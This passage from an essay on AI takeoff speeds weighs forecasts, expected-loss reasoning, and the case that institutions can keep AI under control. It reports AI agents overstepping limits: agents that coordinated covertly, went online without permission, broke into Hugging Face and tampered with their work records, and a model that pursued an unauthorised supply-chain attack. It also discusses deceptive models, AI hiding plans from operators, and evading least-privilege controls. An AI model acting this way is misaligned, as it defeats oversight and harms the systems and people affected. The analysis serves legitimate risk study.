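In the usual argument for a fast takeoff, progress gets much harder, but automated researchers increase the research effort even faster. In Byrnes's version, progress is easy enough that takeoff is sharp even if the effort stays the same. AI systems would do AI research towards the end, but this would only shorten an already short period. Byrnes could therefore be right even if hardware savings ended at 25-fold and the returns to research on language models were below 1.

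Ryan Greenblatt, replying to the post, doubted that the new design would arrive almost complete. He thought early versions would probably be far less efficient than a brain, so someone would first get useful work out of them on a huge cluster, perhaps in combination with a language model. He expected this to happen more than a year before a gaming chip could train a superhuman system. He also noted that today's language models took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core. He estimated that an AlphaZero-like system would need 30 to 300 times more computation to get from a skilled human's level to well above the best player's.

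Byrnes answered that early versions would only do things language models can already do, so they would belong to the long period in which the new design seems irrelevant. One commenter argued that evolution works in small steps, so the brain must consist of parts that are useful separately. Another replied that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece.

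The compute estimate is also unusually low. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A thousandth of that is 1/400 of Jacob Cannell's lowest estimate for training a human brain.

Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, like a code library or a search engine. He used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a long-unsolved problem can have a simple answer. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A language model that can help with such a proof might also help find the brain's algorithm, in which case self-improvement would start the takeoff after all. Byrnes says he isn't sure this would matter, because the same dangerous period would follow.

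The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that the last stretch of research would take 30 person-years rather than 30,000.

### What a smooth record can show

The gains from using AI to develop AI have mostly been modest so far, but that is weak evidence against a threshold above which the acceleration sustains itself. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, feedback of strength f eventually makes a growing company's progress 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast as it would be without AI, and the threshold is at f = 1. Progress is 1.25 times as fast at 0.2, and 2.3 times as fast at 0.56, the value suggested by reports from Anthropic's staff. An equal increase in feedback, to 0.92, would make it 12.5 times as fast. Someone who had seen only the rise from 1.25 to 2.3 would have little reason to expect the next rise to be so much larger.

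Suppose a person gives a 20% chance that such a threshold lies ahead, and thinks a smooth record so far was 90% likely with a threshold ahead and certain without one. After seeing the smooth record, they should lower their estimate only to about 18%.

METR's economists wrote that a rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out, but this is equally weak evidence for a takeoff. The statement would be true whether the probability was 60% or one in a million, and nobody can rule out a sudden stall next year either. Measurements of the feedback itself, such as how strong it is and whether it is growing or shrinking, are much more informative.

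### What forecasters expect

In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%.

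The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration, because superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such events. These medians could easily change with a different sample, since there were only 18 participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

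A more recent estimate assumes that AI already does all the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The estimate leaves out shortages of chips and data.

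Forecasts have also changed quickly. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a takeoff during 2027. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%.

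Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted it as meaning that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. They now think AI good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

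In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Croxton (2026) covered the same wave of revisions in *'I was seriously wrong'* for the news site Defense One.

Other panels have underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, although the test had only 15 problems.

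None of these forecasts directly gives the probability of a fast takeoff, since a superhuman AI researcher could still take years to produce far superhuman AI. Their errors also go in both directions, so a single number is not very reliable. But if Lifland and colleagues are roughly right, a fast takeoff might not be rare enough to count as a black swan.

### Small probabilities and large losses

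Many people argue that even an unlikely takeoff deserves most of the attention. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose a catastrophic takeoff would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and AI would otherwise cause a loss of 1 unit through ordinary harm.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Expected loss from ordinary harm | Catastrophe's share of the total |
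|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |

With these losses, even someone who is 99% sure that no catastrophe will happen should devote almost all their concern to the possibility of one. People who put the risk at 0.5% and people who put it at 18% would agree on this, because the catastrophe makes up at least 98% of the expected loss under either estimate.

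The objection to this reasoning is that it can justify acting on any scenario with a probability above zero, if the imagined loss is large enough. In an extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. The same reasoning can also support opposite actions, such as slowing AI down and not slowing it down, because a slowdown might, with some tiny probability, delay the cure for a plague that would otherwise kill everyone.

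This objection is strong when someone has made up the probability, but much weaker when the probability is 1% or 10% and there is a known mechanism with some measurable parts. Even then, a large expected loss doesn't justify every precaution. With the losses in the table, a measure that costs 5 units is worth taking if it cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9%, which reduces the expected loss by 10 units, but not if it cuts the risk only to 0.99%, which reduces it by 1 unit.

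### Early signs

Several measurements could separate the bounded-speedup view from the fast-takeoff view before a takeoff was under way.

| What to measure | If the gains are bounded | If progress will keep accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements AI finds | mostly faster code, with shrinking gains | more and more better training methods and data |
| Time for software efficiency to double, with chips for experiments held fixed | constant or rising | falling with each doubling |
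| Extra research productivity per point on Epoch AI's capability index | stays below about 15% | rises above 15% |
| Share of research AI does with little supervision | levels off after routine work | extends to work that needs judgement |
| Open-ended projects that take people a month | AI remains worse than people | AI outperforms people |

The third threshold assumes that the returns to research are about 1. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment that the productivity gain per point must have been rising recently. The fourth measure has also changed quickly. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

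In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to track how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speedup and measure how long the remainder takes to double, which happens each time the speedup goes from 1.5-fold to 2-fold, then to 3-fold, then to 5-fold. This is easy to calculate, but companies often estimate the speedup by asking their own staff.

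Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want governments to consider requiring companies to report such figures in a standard form, including how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

Byrnes's scenario might not show up in any of these measurements. The sign would be a small system that learns with little human text and does something language models can't. Byrnes estimates that far superhuman AI would then be at most two years away.

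## Can AI systems be dangerous before they are superhuman?

Takeoff forecasts are about how fast AI's abilities grow, which is a separate question from how much ability a system needs to do great harm. People arguing about self-improvement often merge the two. One LessWrong commenter calls recursive self-improvement an unpredictable black swan and guesses that better utilisation, sparsity and quantisation would make an early human-level AI only 1.5 to 5 times faster. The commenter still thinks AI could threaten human survival. Self-play, in which a program learns by competing against itself, has already produced superhuman players of Go, chess and complicated video games. If engineers could turn a field of engineering into a game like this, the commenter would give AI an 80% chance of becoming superhuman in it and an 18% chance of matching the best people. Software is a good candidate, because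 a computer can often check whether a program works.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib doubts that an AI acting on its own would improve itself at all. A more capable successor might pursue different goals and get rid of the original, the same danger that people see in building AI. Salib therefore predicts that, if it were up to the AI systems, progress would pause near the human level until they could reliably pass their own goals on to their successors. He still thinks that AI short of superintelligence could do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. His argument applies less to today's development, in which companies tell AI systems to help build their successors and the systems mostly do so.

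### What a bounded saving buys

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a model that works as well as a competent engineer. The 25-fold efficiency gain estimated earlier for utilisation, precision and sparsity would let the same chips run 2.5 million copies, each as capable as before. That estimate was for training, and the gain for running a model could be higher or lower because inference depends more on memory bandwidth. A company that already used its chips well might gain only 2.2-fold, enough for 220,000 copies.

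Even without removing any waste, a company could have an AI workforce larger than any human laboratory's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that OpenAI stops serving customers and that an expert-level model needs no more computing power than today's models.

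The savings reduce memory needs much less. Storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the space they need fourfold, but better utilisation doesn't reduce it at all. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights fit on five H100s instead of 17, or on one of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers instead of three.

Sparsity makes the memory problem worse. Ant Group's mixture-of-experts model matched a dense model while using a seventh of the computation, but it had 2.9 times as many weights to store. Even with its weights stored in 4 bits, it would take up about 70% of the space of the dense model in 16 bits. Sparsity therefore mostly helps large companies, which can spread the weights over many chips and share them among many copies.

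Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights so that they take up less memory, helps people who lack the developer's hardware. A model with 30 billion weights needs 60 gigabytes in 16 bits but only about 17 in a 4-bit format, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Once a developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, this reduction can greatly increase the number of people able to run the model. The quantised model is no better than the original, and rounding may make it slightly worse.

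### When numbers can replace ability

More copies can do more work, but that doesn't mean they can do harder work. If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | With 100,000 attempts | With 2.5 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | almost certain | almost certain |
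| 1 in a million | 10% | 92% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| none | 0% | 0% |

A 25-fold saving makes a big difference in the second row, where the problem is barely within the model's reach, but none in the last row, where the model lacks an idea that the problem requires. Real copies do worse than the formula predicts because they share the same training, so if one copy overlooks something, the others probably will too.

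Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. This is easy when looking for a flaw in a program, because a test can show whether the flaw is real, but very hard when planning a political campaign, because nobody can try a million plans on the same election. Making many attempts therefore makes up for limited ability best in fields where results are easy to check reliably, which are also the fields in which AI has improved fastest.

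Speed can make an AI system dangerous even when it does nothing that a person couldn't. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The attack has 32 steps and would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Skilled human teams are also expensive and need to sleep, while the use of a model is limited by how many chips someone can rent.

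### Small gains on many levels

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, argued in 2018 that AI could become far more powerful without a runaway loop. He listed six levels on which it could improve: hardware, learning, code, goals, the number of copies, and outside resources such as money. Together these have about 30 sublevels. Turchin expected improvement on each sublevel to run out quickly, so he assumed only one doubling for each. If the gains multiply, the total improvement is 2³⁰, or about a billionfold.

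Turchin supported multiplying the gains with an example from computer chess. Adding processors and making each processor faster both bring diminishing returns, but the two effects multiply. Other improvements overlap more. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was only about two thirds of the product of the separate gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. The same overlap would cut Turchin's billionfold gain to about a millionfold. If only ten of the 30 sublevels yielded any improvement, the gain would be only 1,000-fold, even with full multiplication.

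Turchin compared his system to a billion people, but a billion average workers are not a billion times as clever as one. His estimate for an AI still confined to its developer's computers is lower, at 10- to 1,000-fold. He thought this would make it a serious adversary, though not a superintelligence. All these figures are guesses. The list is still a useful corrective to the bounded-speedup view, because the 25-fold estimate covers only a few of the list's entries. The total could be large even if each entry has a firm limit.

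Turchin also pointed out that uneven ability can itself be dangerous. A system might be excellent at writing code but poor at understanding what people want, so it could do damage that a better-rounded system would avoid.

### A transformed world without a sudden jump

Paul Christiano expects AI to change the world a great deal before any system improves itself into superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so someone will build the worse version first. That version would already bring very fast economic growth and great military power. By his economic test, even a slow takeoff includes a doubling of world output within four years. That requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by about 3%.

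*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what comes before it. Christiano thinks AI research is one skilled job among many, and that AI will probably surpass people at a good share of the others first. He predicted in 2022 that by the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year elsewhere, and more likely about a trillion. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may have reached that doubling in 2026, so economists could soon check this prediction.

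Yudkowsky replies that a small technical difference can have a huge effect in the world. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but have not built even part of a nuclear power station. An AI that could hide 95% of a plan from its operators would gain nothing by starting it, while one that could hide all of it might succeed. AI could also become very good at designing vaccines without much effect on economic growth, because trials and approvals take up most of the time needed to bring a vaccine into use. So steady technical progress could lead to sudden harm after years in which weaker systems seemed safe.

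If Christiano is right, the dangers begin earlier but come with more warning. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well but not unambiguously safer, because AI would cause massive economic and social change before it became superhuman. Governments would have to deal with the most dangerous systems while coping with the effects of earlier ones.

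### The case that institutions can cope

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A model that can write any program has little power if it can't run programs on important computers. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they try to give them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining power.

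The tools for this mostly come from older branches of engineering:

- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system does something unexpected.
- Under the rule of "least privilege", a system gets access only to what its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Designers make its actions reversible wherever they can.

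Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety to be manageable. Many industries have cut such corners, including steamboats, meatpacking and aviation, until regulators made companies bear the cost. In self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. But regulators can respond to one car crash before the next because crashes are visible and local, which may not be true of harm from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they acknowledge that a company controlling almost every consumer device could do catastrophic damage before it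 suffered commercially.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes most of this. It rejects six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough without alignment. The last disagreement matters most here. Least privilege works well on a program that does nothing unexpected with its permissions, but it is harder to apply to an AI system that does research, because such a system needs access to code, chips and other models to be useful and may be better than its overseers at finding gaps in the restrictions.

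### What happened in 2026

Research on persuasion directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These systems are superhuman at persuasion, though they are far from superhuman in general.

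It does not refute the prediction, however. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test based on donations, because people often give to charity willingly. Covert influence also seems much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had a chatbot quietly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

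Security gives stronger evidence that current AI systems can be dangerous, and also that they help defenders. AI has found so many software flaws that organisations are racing to repair them, but a hurried patch can break a working system. According to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. The government and the affected companies found no sign that the month's outages were linked or caused by an attack.

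On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Institutions therefore did much of what Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, since researchers had prepared a replacement years in advance and the companies told the US government before making the announcement. But the warning depended on who found the weaknesses. Replacing the cryptography also takes longer than finding the weaknesses did, and even these two companies don't expect to finish switching until the first half of 2027.

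Other incidents that year involved systems acting outside their instructions. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had assigned about 1,200 internal agents to work separately on security tests. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their work. Each agent was a capable hacker but didn't have to be a genius, and together they got further than the test's designers had planned for.

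There were other cases. Anthropic investigated three real-world incidents in its own security tests that summer, and the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour in one of its tests. In October, the institute examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other programs rely on). People discovered and studied these incidents, and none became a catastrophe. That supports the view that slow progress leaves time to learn from failures, although we can learn little from these cases about incidents that nobody noticed.

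The clearest example of a correction between generations is OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The tests evidently worked well enough to stop a release, but OpenAI chose the standards and made the decision itself.

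A company that decides not to release a model still has the model internally. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their released ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These views are opinions rather than measurements, but the employees have seen the models and have a financial interest in releasing them.

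The 2026 record makes it hard to argue that AI must be superhuman in general before it becomes dangerous. But it doesn't show that present systems could cause a disaster on the scale Salib has in mind. To cause one, an AI system would have to get through many barriers in a row, some of them physical, while people tried to stop it.

### What a fast takeoff would add

A fast takeoff would make most of these problems harder by leaving less time to deal with them. Suppose a full set of safety tests takes six weeks. If a new model arrives every six months, its developer has 20 weeks after testing to fix any problems found before the next one arrives. If a new model arrives every month, the next one arrives before the developer has finished testing the last, and the developer may already be using that untested model to build a third. Ord identifies this generation time as decisive for the speed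 of an explosion, and it also determines how much testing is possible.

About two months passed between the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. In Forethought's median simulation of full automation, software efficiency at first doubles every 11 days, so it could double five times in a period that long.

Errors could also carry over from one generation of AI systems to the next. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors worry that a misaligned system could "poison" its successors during development. As people do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice the problem and less of the expertise needed to fix it. They could ask other AI systems to check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable.

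A fast takeoff would also increase the advantage of whoever is ahead. One estimate from May 2026 puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. What that lag is worth depends on the rate of progress:

| Speed of software progress | Efficiency gap after four months |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 1.4-fold |
| Doubling every month | 16-fold |
| Doubling every 11 days | about 2,000-fold |

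The follower might reach the same point four months later, but the leader could do a great deal in the meantime. A state could turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. A company or a branch of government with secret access to much better AI could escape the usual checks on its power. If progress were gradual, competitors and regulators would have systems almost as good as the leader's.

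The table shows a gap in software efficiency, which overstates the gap in practical power because laboratories still have to wait for experiments and armies still have to build weapons. Defence can speed up too, especially in computer security, where programs can find and repair flaws as quickly as other programs exploit them. Defence is harder in biology. AI might design a vaccine as fast as it designs a virus, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients.

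### Precautions under each view

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient and helping useful AI spread. In a presentation of the same argument, Narayanan says of the world's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." He and Kapoor oppose what they call extraordinary government intervention, the subject of a later essay introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). According to Stephen Downes, who disagrees with the essay, they object that such measures restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government.

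These objections are strongest if progress is gradual, because governments can then wait for evidence and respond to each harm as it appears. People who take a fast takeoff seriously answer that the evidence might come too late. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors want policymakers to consider limits on how fast capabilities can grow, ways to pause particular automated research projects, and tools to verify international agreements. They concede that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favours.

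| Precaution | If progress is gradual | If progress could suddenly accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software and replacing weak cryptography | can keep pace with new threats | has to be largely finished beforehand |
| Spreading access to strong models | helps defenders and limits concentrations of power | also spreads dangerous abilities before defences are ready |
| Limits on automated AI research | probably cost more than they gain | may be the only way to keep time for testing |
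| Reports of incidents and outside audits | show which harms need a response | give early warning of acceleration |
| Isolated computers for risky tests | prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face | also make it harder for a dangerous system to escape |

The last two precautions make sense under either view. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Bengio, developers are already adopting "defence-in-depth", several layers of safeguards so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. But the layers need to fail for different reasons. If the same kind of model writes the code, monitors it and reviews the alarms, one blind spot could make all three fail.

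The most obvious gap is in mandatory incident reporting. The legal research group LawAI argues that voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. It calls for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate incidents, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The EU has a reporting rule, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds that the rule has important limits and could leave incidents like the one at Hugging Face unreported.

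Governments also need people who can understand such reports. *Radical Optionality* argues that building the institutions to govern transformative AI will take years, so the work has to begin before the capabilities arrive. Expert staff and secure testing facilities would be useful even if self-improvement never got beyond a 25-fold saving.

Requiring government approval before a release would keep a dangerous model away from the public, but it wouldn't stop the developer from using that model to build the next one. Helen Toner of CSET, in remarks quoted by the advocacy group Encode, warns that it would also lengthen the time when only the company has access to its most advanced systems. If progress is gradual, outsiders would lose a few months of useful work and independent study. In a fast takeoff, the company could build several generations of models in those months without anyone outside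 examining them.
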